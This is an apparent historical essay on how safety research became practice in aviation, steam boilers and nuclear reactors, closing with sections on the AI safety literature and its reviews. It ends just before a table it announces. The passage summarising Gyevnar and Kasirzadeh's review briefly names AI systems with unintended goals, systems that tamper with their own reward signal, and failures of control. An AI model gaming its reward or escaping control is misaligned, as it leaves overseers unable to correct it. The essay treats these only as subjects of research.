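An instruction to make an aircraft pleasant to fly is too vague to help a designer much. In the mid-1930s Edward Warner, a consultant to the Douglas Aircraft Company, wrote the first American set of requirements for flying qualities for a new airliner, the DC-4. Engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aviation research body, then developed requirements for aircraft in general and published them in 1943.

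Engineers put instruments on aircraft to record how far and how hard pilots moved the controls and how the aircraft responded. They compared these measurements with pilots' comments on each aircraft, looked for quantities that separated good handling from bad, and set limits on them. For example, if a pilot had complained of heavy controls, a specification could limit the stick force needed for a given manoeuvre. *What engineers know and how they know it* (Vincenti, 1990) includes a case study of the history of these specifications from 1918 to 1943.

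Limits of this kind let a designer look for bad handling before an aircraft's first flight. But they came partly from pilots' opinions, so if pilots had grown used to a dangerous trait in their aircraft, engineers could have written it into the specification. Accident records provided a separate check.

### A bibliography that somebody could count

*Bibliography of aeronautics* (Brockett, 1910) is an unusually good place for historians to start if they ask the Model T question about aircraft. Paul Brockett, a librarian at the Smithsonian, tried to list everything published about flight, and filled 940 pages. A review in the Aeronautical Journal, on the same page as Bryan's letter in *Flight of Birds and the Conquest of the Air*, puts the number of entries up to July 1909 at 13,187. Very few people had flown an aeroplane by then, so a large literature existed before there was any aeroplane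 industry, though much of it concerned balloons, birds and machines that never flew.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the safety entries in the bibliography. A researcher could first count entries about accidents and safety devices, then add stability, balance and control, and finally structural strength and engine reliability. The ratio between the narrowest and widest totals would show how much the count depends on the definition of safety. A random sample of 400 entries would give a rough estimate for the wider groups, with a margin of error of about three percentage points if 10% of the sample qualified. A narrow group that made up only 1% of the bibliography would contribute about four entries to the sample, so the researcher would have to search the whole bibliography for that group.

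A later volume, Brockett's *Bibliography of Aeronautics, 1920-1921* (1925), shows some of the difficulties. It lists 16 titles and four cross-references under "Accidents". Judging by the titles, several are news reports of crashes and a few are statistics or analyses. Other safety items are listed elsewhere, including an article on safety, comfort and economy under "Aerodrome" and a German one on medical precautions for air passengers under its author's name. A search for English words would miss the German article.

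The entries also differ greatly in size. Six of them are volumes of reports by Britain's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which the government set up in 1909 to direct research. Together they contain 317 technical papers, on subjects including stability and the strength of structures. Some of these papers also have their own entries, such as one on how freely hinged rudders behave. Counting entries would therefore give a volume of 50 papers on structural strength the same weight as a magazine's report of a crash, and would count some research twice.

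### Accidents as evidence

People began to write about the causes of flying accidents almost as soon as flying became common. The 1910 index of the magazine Flight, which Grace's Guide reproduces, lists three pages for "Accidents and their morals" and another for accident statistics. However, finding out why a crash happened takes much more work than drawing a moral from it.

Britain's Royal Aero Club set up a Public Safety and Accidents Investigation Committee to look into serious accidents. It first investigated a crash at Brooklands in May 1912 that killed the pilot, E. V. B. Fisher, and his passenger. According to Historic Wings (2013), the committee used methods from the start that later became standard. It held hearings over several days, questioned witnesses, searched for flaws in the aircraft and asked the makers of the airframe and engine about defects. An inquiry like this could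 show what had probably caused one crash, but not whether the same cause was common.

In the United States, the Army, the Navy and the Department of Commerce used different definitions to describe aircraft accidents, so nobody could safely compare their figures. In 1928 a NACA committee with members from all three met sixteen times and produced a common method, set out in *Aircraft Accidents*. The report defined an accident as an event during the operation of an aircraft that injured or killed someone, or that caused appreciable damage through impact or fire. A collision between two aircraft counted as one accident.

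The method let an analyst divide an accident among several causes. If an engine failed and the pilot then made an avoidable mistake, the analyst might assign 80% of the accident to the pilot and 20% to the engine, then split the pilot's share equally between poor judgement and poor technique. The percentages were judgements, but the analyst had to state them. The committee admitted that the division between people and equipment was somewhat arbitrary, since every defect in an aircraft comes from a mistake by someone who designed, built, inspected or maintained it. It decided to count only the mistakes of people operating the aircraft as personnel errors, so that equipment defects would still be recorded as such.

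The biggest improvement was to classify each accident by what happened as well as by its cause. Pilots' errors accounted for more than half of all accidents, but this suggested no obvious remedy. When the committee sorted the same accidents by type, tail spins, in which a stalled aircraft falls while rotating, were by far the most common kind of fatal accident. Designers could make aircraft less likely to spin, and instructors could teach pilots to avoid spins and recover from them. The form also had a category for failures that had not led to an accident, such as an engine failure followed by a safe landing, because these were useful warnings.

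NACA's engineers also flew aircraft to test supposed causes of accidents. For *The Behavior of conventional airplanes in situations thought to lead to most crashes*, they tested ten aircraft in two situations. In one, a pilot making a forced landing tries to stretch the glide and stalls. In the other, the engine fails at low altitude just after take-off. All the aircraft remained stable and controllable after an engine failure in a steep climb. The engineers concluded that the serious accidents probably happened afterward, when pilots hit the ground while trying to turn, or stalled in the glide and fell into a spin.

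The Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics offered a $100,000 prize to encourage safer aircraft designs. To win its safe-aircraft competition, which ended in January 1930, an aircraft had to, among other things, fly under control at 35 miles per hour and land in a very short space. The Curtiss Tanager, the only entrant to pass every test, won. Its wings had flaps and slots, which let it fly slowly without stalling. Curtiss never put the Tanager into production, so the design did little for safety directly, though flaps and slots later became common on airliners.

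### Accident rates

By the end of the 1920s, the US Department of Commerce was analysing civil aircraft accidents "no matter how minor", as Aviation Week (1929) put it. It began producing accident rates once it could compare accidents with miles flown. *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933) reports that scheduled American air services flew 24,668,414 miles in the first half of 1932 and had 67 accidents, or one every 368,185 miles. Only six of these killed passengers, or one every 4.1 million miles. Accidents of all kinds were therefore about eleven times as common as those that killed passengers, so a reader would have to know which kind a rate covered before comparing airlines or years.

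The fatal accident rate was also very uncertain. If chance alone decided when accidents happened, six fatal accidents in half a year would be consistent with a long-run rate of anywhere from about one per 11 million miles to one per 1.9 million. An airline could have become safer and still had a worse half-year. The count of all accidents is steadier because it is larger, but minor accidents don't necessarily have the same causes as fatal ones.

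Later records cover far more flying and show a much lower risk. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that airline passengers worldwide faced a risk of death of about one per 350,000 boardings from 1968 through 1977 and one per 13.7 million from 2018 through 2022, a fall of about 97%. Research helped, but so did better engines, navigation, training and air traffic control, and the rates alone can't show how much each contributed.

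### What engineers knew before the Comet failures

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline withdrew its Comets while engineers made changes to guard against every cause they could think of, including fire. Flights resumed in March, and on 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

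The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads slowly crack a part that could bear any one of them. Engineers had studied fatigue since railway axles began to break in the nineteenth century, and they knew it could destroy aircraft. In 1945 an airliner in Australia had crashed after fatigue broke off a wing. De Havilland also knew that the Comet's cabin would stretch a little on every flight, because the air inside was kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The company designed the cabin to withstand two and a half times the normal pressure difference, more than the British rules required, and believed that a cabin this strong would not fail from fatigue during its working life.

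De Havilland tested this belief in 1953 by repeatedly pressurising a section of cabin, which lasted about 18,000 cycles, well over the 10,000 flights the company wanted. Yet the Comet lost near Elba had made only 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples about 900. After the second loss, government engineers at Farnborough put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate flights. It burst after about 3,060 real and simulated flights combined.

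The test section had lasted so long partly because de Havilland had already used it for a strength test at about twice the normal pressure. That load permanently stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding metal squeezed those points, which made cracks grow more slowly. Passenger Comets had received a much milder pressure test, so they had less of this protection. De Havilland had also underestimated the stress near the corners of the windows and other openings, and did not know how widely fatigue life could vary between cabins.

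The designers therefore knew about the hazard and had test results that seemed to show they had controlled it. Testing more sections with the same history would have repeated the bias. De Havilland gave later Comets thicker skin and redesigned windows, and testing a complete airframe for fatigue became a normal part of developing an airliner.

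## From published knowledge to safe practice in steam boilers and nuclear reactors

Engineers had known about metal fatigue for about a century when it destroyed two Comets. A published finding usually has to get through five steps before it protects anyone. People have to believe it, and designers and operators have to hear of it. Then a code has to require the remedy, inspectors have to check for it, and somebody has to be able to stop a machine that fails the check. The share of machines that end up safer is roughly:

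share protected = b × r × c × i × e

Each letter is the proportion of machines that pass one step (belief, reach, code, inspection, enforcement), out of those that passed the step before. If every proportion is 80%, the remedy protects 33% of machines. If the research were so convincing that everybody believed it, this would rise to only 41%. The formula is a simplification, because a good idea can spread from workshop to workshop without a code, and a law can make people follow advice they don't believe.

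### Why high-pressure boilers burst

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run, and steamboat owners adopted them. Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) describes how knowledge of boilers fell behind knowledge of engines. Engineers fitted valves to release excess steam and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Nobody fully understood what happened inside a boiler, and operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

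Part of the problem is simple to state now. In a thin cylindrical boiler, the steam stretches the metal with a stress of:

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical boiler on the western rivers as 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in its plates was about 9,200 pounds per square inch. Sound, cool iron can take several times that. But corrosion that eats away half the thickness doubles the stress. Iron also weakens when it gets very hot, so if the water drops below a plate that the fire is heating, the boiler can burst at its ordinary working pressure.

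People had suggested useful precautions long before anyone did this research. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council couldn't say why boilers exploded, but recommended testing them much as gunmakers tested barrels. It also wanted two safety valves on each boiler, one locked to prevent tampering. The council sent these proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

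### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on how to prevent such accidents. He hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, had just set up its own committee on explosions, which planned to send out questionnaires because it had no money for experiments. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list that he expected to cost about $1,500, and Ingham approved it. Invention & Technology calls this the first time the federal government advanced money for private research.

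One group of experimenters built an iron boiler and a smaller glass one, in which they could compare the true water level with the level on the gauge. They also burst boilers in an abandoned quarry. Their results contradicted several popular beliefs.

| What people believed | What the experiments showed |
|---|---|
| Water in an overheated boiler splits into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen explodes | The water does not split |
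| Water added to very hot steam flashes into more steam and bursts the boiler | The pressure falls, and falls further when more water goes in |
| Only a sudden rise in pressure can burst a boiler | A slow rise can burst it too |
| A plug of fusible alloy melts reliably at a set temperature | Steam pressure can squeeze out some of the ingredients and change the alloy |

Bache fixed the faulty plugs by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, which exposed it to the heat but not the pressure. A second group, under Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures. The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837. It recommended inspection and certification of boilers, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

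This tiny literature already contained most of what a good boiler law would need, but it hardly reached the people who ran boilers. Apart from the instalments in the Institute's journal, the printers made only 500 copies, and people were still confused about why boilers exploded in the debates of the following decade. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the Institute's work. Langlois and colleagues suggest that popular understanding changed around then, thirteen years after the original report.

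Another finding could not be applied until better materials were available. The experimenters concluded that gauge cocks, the taps that crews opened to judge a boiler's water level, were inadequate. A glass tube is much easier to read, but steam clouded the glass. Glass gauges became practical only around 1850, when manufacturers developed a glass that stayed clear.

### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

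Congress showed little interest in the Institute's recommendations until April 1838, when the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati and killed more than 150 people. The law it passed that year required boiler inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them. Owners paid the inspector $5 per inspection, his only income from the work, so many inspections were careless and some were fraudulent. Even a careful inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many steamboat owners couldn't afford to pay damages.

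In 1852 Congress replaced this arrangement for passenger boats. The government now paid the inspectors, who could order changes at any time and license engineers and pilots. Once a year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. This was much safer than testing with steam, because water hardly expands when a boiler splits. The law also capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required a locked safety valve, 35 years after the Philadelphia panel had recommended one.

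Langlois and colleagues estimated explosions and deaths per mile that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. The totals below are sums of their yearly figures.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 21.1 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 9.0 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

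The 1838 law looks effective in this table, but the explosion rate had been falling since the 1820s. When the researchers allowed for that trend, the average age of the boats and how crowded they were, they found that the law had no measurable effect. With the same allowances, the explosion rate was about 65% lower after the 1852 law. The effect disappeared when they moved the assumed date of the 1852 law back to 1850 or 1848, which supports the view that something changed in 1852 itself.

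The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), presented these laws as the government's answer to a failing, unregulated system. Langlois and colleagues reply that the system was becoming safer all along, through what another historian called "plodding progress" by craftsmen. For example, older pumps ran off the main engine and stopped feeding the boiler when the boat stopped, so most explosions happened at or near docks. The newer "doctor" pump ran separately and kept the water level up. Crews knew that low water was dangerous even though they couldn't explain why, so they could improve their practice without a better theory.

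Their case is weaker for the years just before the 1852 law. Between 1839–1844 and 1845–1852, the explosion rate fell only from 9.9 to 8.6 per billion person-miles, and the death rate rose from 76 to 99. The doctor pump also spread in the years just before 1852, so it may explain some of the improvement credited to the law. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation, but they measured the effect of the law, not of the research.

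They also projected explosion rates without the law, assuming earlier patterns had continued. Those rates imply about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with 47 in the table. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. If the projection is right, much of the law's effect was to bring forward improvements that would have come anyway, which still saved lives in the meantime.

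### Insurers and the boiler code

The 1852 law did not cover boilers in factories. According to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people, and the largest group was in sawmills and other woodworking mills. By 1897 there was about one explosion a day. There were also many more boilers by then, so these counts don't show whether individual boilers had become more dangerous.

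Insurers were the first to inspect factory boilers on a large scale. A disastrous explosion in 1854 led British steam users to form an inspection association in Manchester the next year, and in 1859 another company combined inspection with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this combination to the United States in 1866. An insurer has a better reason to inspect carefully than an inspector who earns $5 whatever he finds, because the insurer pays for the explosion if it misses a defect. Inspection took about half of all premium income, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*.

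American inspectors found 1,685,920 boiler defects between 1906 and 1915, and considered about 11% of them dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 412 cases of low water, 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Researchers already understood these hazards. Fitch argues that inspection reduces losses. This is plausible, but he was writing for insurers, and owners who buy insurance may look after their boilers better even without inspection.

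Insurance was voluntary, however, and Britain did much better once it enforced high standards. The Board of Trade published yearly explosion statistics from 1882 and held formal investigations. In one set of four, the courts found someone to blame for three of the explosions and ordered payments of costs totalling £780. Leveson reports that in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice Britain's population. A proper comparison would need the number of boilers in each country, but that is unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference. American engineers could read the same research as British ones, so the difference probably arose in the steps between published research and safe practice.

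One of those explosions, in March 1905, levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1911, ASME formed a committee to write a code that every state could use, and chose a former member of the Massachusetts board to chair it. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was a single book of 114 small pages.

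A code written by a private society has no legal force until a government adopts it. In December 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector and six others founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce ASME's code uniformly in every state. Most states and Canadian provinces eventually wrote the code into law. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding" but gives no accident rate, so its account is a poor basis for judging how much the code itself achieved.

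An effective binding rule came 16 years after the Franklin Institute's 1836 report for passenger steamboats, and 72 years after it for factory boilers in Massachusetts. Other states took longer. The Institute's research had taken about six years. More experiments might have improved the details, but they would not have given an inspector the power to shut down a boiler.

### Leveson's comparison with software

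In the early 1990s, Leveson saw the same weaknesses in the software that controlled dangerous machines. Hardware had improved faster than software engineering, as engines had improved faster than boilers. Many programmers lacked training in safety or in the machines their software controlled, and people blamed operators for accidents that poor design had made likely. She also thought software researchers put too much effort into inventing tools and too little into finding out whether they worked.

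Her best example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority result. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical parts wear out at different times, but programmers working separately can still make the same mistake. Several experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions failed independently, yet designers of most computerised airliners were using the method anyway. Like the lead plugs in early boilers, it was a remedy based on a mistaken idea of how failures happen.

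Leveson preferred simple designs that engineers could check. She contrasted a Canadian reactor's shutdown program, which had about 6,000 lines of code, with the 100,000-line program proposed for Britain's Sizewell B reactor. She chose the parallels to make an argument, and the number of lines alone doesn't show which reactor was safer. But her warning about assuming independence also applies to how nuclear engineers had been calculating accident risk.

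### Studying reactor accidents before they happened

Boilermakers learned from thousands of explosions, each of which did local damage. Learning about reactors this way was unacceptable because one bad accident might contaminate a whole region. The American government, which at first owned the technology, wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. But insurers had no accident records to set premiums from, and companies were reluctant to build without protection from enormous claims. So the government paid for studies of reactor accidents that had never happened.

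In March 1957, months before the first large American nuclear power station began operating, the Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a study of possible reactor accidents. WASH-740 estimated that in the worst case, with a large release of radioactive material near a city, an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. It included no calculated probability for such an accident, only experts' opinions that it was very unlikely. Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and provided government compensation. The study thus quickly affected who would pay for an accident, but it contained no instructions to help operators prevent one.

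Researchers then concentrated on accidents in which a large cooling pipe suddenly breaks. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, so emergency pumps must replace the lost water quickly. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pushed much of the emergency water out through the break before it reached the model core. The model was very small and differed from a real reactor, but the result alarmed people, and the Commission held public hearings in 1972 and 1973. Some specialists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the cooling rules.

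The hearings produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript and led to stricter binding rules by early 1974, including a limit of 2,200°F on the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. That took about three years, compared with sixteen for steamboat boilers. A regulator with the power to license every plant can turn a finding into a rule quickly. But these rules mainly addressed the large-pipe break, and few people at the hearings paid much attention to small leaks or how operators would respond to them.

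### How the Reactor Safety Study combined probabilities

The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, tried to supply the probabilities that WASH-740 had left out. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed it, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version in October 1975. The analysts drew *event trees*, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They estimated the chance that a system would fail from a *fault tree*, which traces the failure back to valves, pumps, power supplies and human mistakes. The frequency of one path through an event tree is:

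frequency = frequency of the first fault × P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault happens once in ten years and that two safety systems each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three will coincide and cause an accident once in 10 million years. But one bad maintenance crew or one flood could disable both systems. If the second system fails one time in ten when the first has failed, the accident will happen once in 100,000 years, a hundred times as often.

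The study's analysts knew about this problem. When they couldn't calculate how much two failures depended on each other, they sometimes took the geometric mean of the probabilities for full independence and full dependence. In this example, the chance that both systems fail is one in a million if they are independent and one in 1,000 if they always fail together, so the geometric mean is about one in 32,000. That is a reasonable compromise if nothing better is available, but the true value could be anywhere between the two extremes.

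WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the risk to the public with the risk from other hazards, including meteorites, and presented reactors very favourably. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But the group found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and it could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also criticised the summary as a poor guide to the report. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

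WASH-1400's most useful result was that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a large part of the risk, but this had very little effect at the NRC. The Lewis group also complained that neither the agency's researchers nor its regulators had changed their priorities to match, and this criticism soon looked more important.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it. The operators, who had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at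 only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and shut off the leak, with no serious damage.

In November 1977 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned in a memo that operators at another plant might make the same mistake. In February 1978 a colleague proposed instructing operators not to cut back the pumps until they were sure the system was full of water. Other staff raised questions, the proposal stalled inside the company, and operators elsewhere didn't receive the instruction.

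On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which was running at nearly full power. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Within minutes the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as the Davis-Besse operators had done. Nobody shut off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

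Leveson argues that equipment failures started and worsened the accident at Three Mile Island, and that the operators, whom many people blamed, didn't have the information to make better decisions. The computer was hours behind in printing alarms. The presidential commission under John Kemeny likewise concluded that design flaws had led to the operators' errors and made them worse. Poor instruments had led operators of both boilers and reactors to misjudge how much water they had. The Franklin Institute had studied that problem in the 1830s, but according to Leveson, nuclear engineers before 1979 took little interest in how control rooms presented information.

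The accident at Three Mile Island was a reason to doubt WASH-1400's estimate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, but it did not prove the estimate wrong. American power reactors had run for well under 1,000 reactor-years by then, so under that estimate the chance of even one melted core was less than 5%. Unlikely events do happen, though, and the estimate was for a more complete melting than the one at Three Mile Island. It is harder to excuse that the operators had not seen a memo containing the right instruction, which the industry already had along with thousands of pages on reactor accidents.

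### What changed after 1979

The NRC ordered plants to install direct indicators of whether relief valves were open, and instruments showing how close the cooling water was to boiling. Operators got new emergency procedures for responding to symptoms, such as falling pressure, even if they didn't know the cause. They also trained more on simulators. Before the end of 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and circulates reports of mishaps so that other plants can learn from events like the one at Davis-Besse.

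The NRC counted 2.38 significant events per American reactor in 1985 and 0.10 in 1997, a fall of about 96%. The count starts six years after the Three Mile Island accident, so it leaves out the first improvements, and it can't separate the effect of the new rules from the effects of better equipment and more experienced staff. It also includes only events that the regulator noticed and judged significant.

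In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the pressure. The NRC had warned plants about this kind of corrosion in 1988. Inspectors and managers had seen signs of it at Davis-Besse for years, but the plant had kept running.

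## What the kind of research shows about AI safety practice

Sorting safety publications by what they contribute can reveal more about practice than counting them, because a count treats them all alike. The NRC's 1988 warning about corrosion shows that somebody had noticed a hazard, the first ASME boiler code shows that engineers had agreed on remedies, and NACA's method for classifying aircraft accidents shows that investigators wanted to compare one failure with another.

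### Seven kinds of safety publication

Warnings are the easiest kind of safety research to produce. A warning shows that somebody has noticed or imagined a hazard, but not that anybody has acted on it. The 1977 memo from an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox was right, but the operators at Three Mile Island never saw it. If a literature consists mostly of warnings, safety practice is probably immature, because people have less reason to warn one another about a hazard they routinely control.

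Accident reports are harder to interpret, because their number can rise either when there are more accidents or when investigators have more access and freedom to find out what went wrong. Reports of near misses are a better sign, since an organisation could usually have kept quiet about them, and other operators can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

An explanation implies that researchers understand the cause of a failure, which helps engineers choose a remedy that addresses it. Practice can improve without an explanation, as it did when steamboat crews adopted the "doctor" pump. Tests imply that researchers have found something to measure. To guide practice, a test also needs a pass mark and conditions that resemble real use. De Havilland's test of the Comet cabin lacked such conditions.

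Remedies imply that somebody has an idea for preventing harm, though the idea may be bad, like the lead plugs in early boilers. Standards imply that people with different interests have agreed on what everyone should do. Standards also give inspectors something to check, but they can address the wrong failure. The American reactor rules of 1974 dealt mainly with breaks in large pipes, but the leak at Three Mile Island came from a valve.

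Failure statistics require the most organisation. People have to agree on what a failure is, report failures even when it embarrasses them, and measure exposure. Publishing these figures doesn't make a technology safe, and American road death rates were very high for decades after they became available. Still, few fields with chaotic practice produce such statistics.

Suppose again that a quarter of fields have mature safety practice, and suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of mature fields and 10% of immature ones publish regular failure rates. By the formula for weighing evidence, finding such rates would raise the probability that a field is mature from 25% to 67%. In the earlier example, a large literature raised it only to about 31%. Low and falling rates would raise it further.

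The kinds of research don't appear in a fixed order, so the latest to arrive doesn't show how far a field has come. Philadelphia's panel recommended remedies for boiler explosions in 1817, 19 years before the Franklin Institute published its explanations. The 1924 conference proposed a standard for brakes long before De Haven studied how people survive impacts. Before nuclear engineers had an accident like Three Mile Island to learn from, they calculated how often reactor cores would melt. A field can have standards without good explanations, so asking which kinds are missing is more useful than asking which came last.

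### Bridges that stand up

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that civil engineers don't treat bridges that stand up as a separate subject. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, use a similar comparison to introduce an interview with Kohli, who then led DeepMind's work on safe and robust AI. Kohli thinks making an AI system reliable is part of making it work at all, just as keeping a bridge up is part of designing it. Wiblin and Harris report that Russell has even suggested that, if this is right, it may be time to retire the term "AI safety research".

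A separate safety literature may shrink as practice matures. Suppose researchers complete 100 safety projects a year, publishing 90 as safety papers and 10 as parts of ordinary design papers. Later they complete 200 a year, publishing 60 as safety papers and 140 as parts of ordinary design papers. The number of safety papers has fallen by a third, although the amount of safety work has doubled.

The history of older technologies supports this only in part. Airliner designers made fatigue testing part of their own work. But road researchers had produced more than 25,000 publications on accidents by 2020, and investigators still write separate reports on serious airline crashes. Designers seem to take over remedies and tests, while accident reports and failure statistics stay separate, partly because the public wants them from someone other than the designer. If every kind of safety publication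 declined at once, neglect or secrecy would be a more likely explanation than maturity.

At least one line of AI safety research has been absorbed into ordinary AI research. Researchers studied how to train language models on human feedback partly to make the models behave as people intended, and the same training made them much better products. But the number of papers labelled as safety research is still rising quickly, so most of the subject has not yet been absorbed.

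### What 383 papers contain

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) made the most thorough attempt to read the peer-reviewed literature. They searched two databases for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following citations from eleven influential papers. After screening and reading, they kept 383, about one in seven.

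The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data or corrupted images. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including research on explaining what opaque models do. Then came badly specified systems and a failure to enforce control, which covered systems whose goals differ from what people want. Smaller groups studied agents that do damage while learning by trial and error, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change over time. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included theoretical work on systems that modify themselves or tamper with their own reward signal and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

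Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by method. Algorithms tested in experiments were the most common, followed by simulations of agents that learn under safety constraints, and then by frameworks for analysis, such as benchmarks, datasets and verification procedures. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without any experiment. Others reviewed earlier work, proposed design processes or made philosophical arguments.

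*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) finds that the AI safety literature has grown steadily since 2016 and covers very diverse risks, and that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test specific ways to reduce those risks. Kasirzadeh thinks these patterns resemble the history of other safety fields, such as aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. She describes the remaining third of the papers as scaffolding of a kind found in any mature safety discipline.

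The resemblance is weak evidence of mature practice, since immature fields can show the same three patterns. In the early 1960s, American road safety had a growing literature, many topics and many proposed remedies, but hardly anyone had tested whether the campaigns to change drivers' behaviour worked. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves observe that the practical algorithms frequently lack rigorous guarantees, and that real-world testing of robots and other physical systems remains fairly limited. Remedies that work in simulation are still some way from being used by operators.

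The way they selected papers also favours some kinds of research over others. Searching for "robust" brings in research on statistical methods that tolerate bad data, which may be one reason why noise and outliers came top. They excluded papers whose lessons applied only to one particular use of AI. That is sensible for a general review, but accident reports and failure statistics usually concern a particular use. One of their eleven starting papers was a timeline of AI failures, yet none of their categories of method is for accident reports or failure rates. The review can't establish how many such publications existed. Because the search ended on 1 November 2023, it also missed most research on today's language models and agents.

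Kasirzadeh's recommendations are better evidence about practice than her three patterns. She wants regulators to require testing against deliberate attacks. She also wants an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, interdisciplinary bodies that audit models and publish advisories, and investment in tools for monitoring systems after release. So she thinks AI still needs standards, accident reports and the means to collect failure statistics. She argues that AI safety belongs among the engineering safety fields and should borrow from them, which could be true even if its practice is decades behind theirs.

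Some safety engineers doubt that the borrowing has started. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, Chambers (2024) complained to a system-safety mailing list that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of work on safety-critical engineering. He had been watching a talk in which Russell said he didn't know how to stop an AI system from misbehaving when nobody has any idea how it works. The email is only one angry opinion, but Chambers and Kasirzadeh could both be right, since Chambers was writing about what companies do and Kasirzadeh about what researchers publish.

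How closely AI safety resembles engineering also depends on the definition of safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad definition that covers all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. It argues that people should judge these efforts on their merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between them. Much of the field will look like ordinary engineering under this definition. Aviation engineers would recognise less of the field if the definition covered only advanced systems that pursue unintended goals.

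### What the conference papers contribute

The 2026 conference count uses a narrower definition and includes much newer work. The table below groups the topics of its 2,328 safety papers by what the papers mainly contribute. The grouping is rough because a paper's topic only suggests what it contributes.

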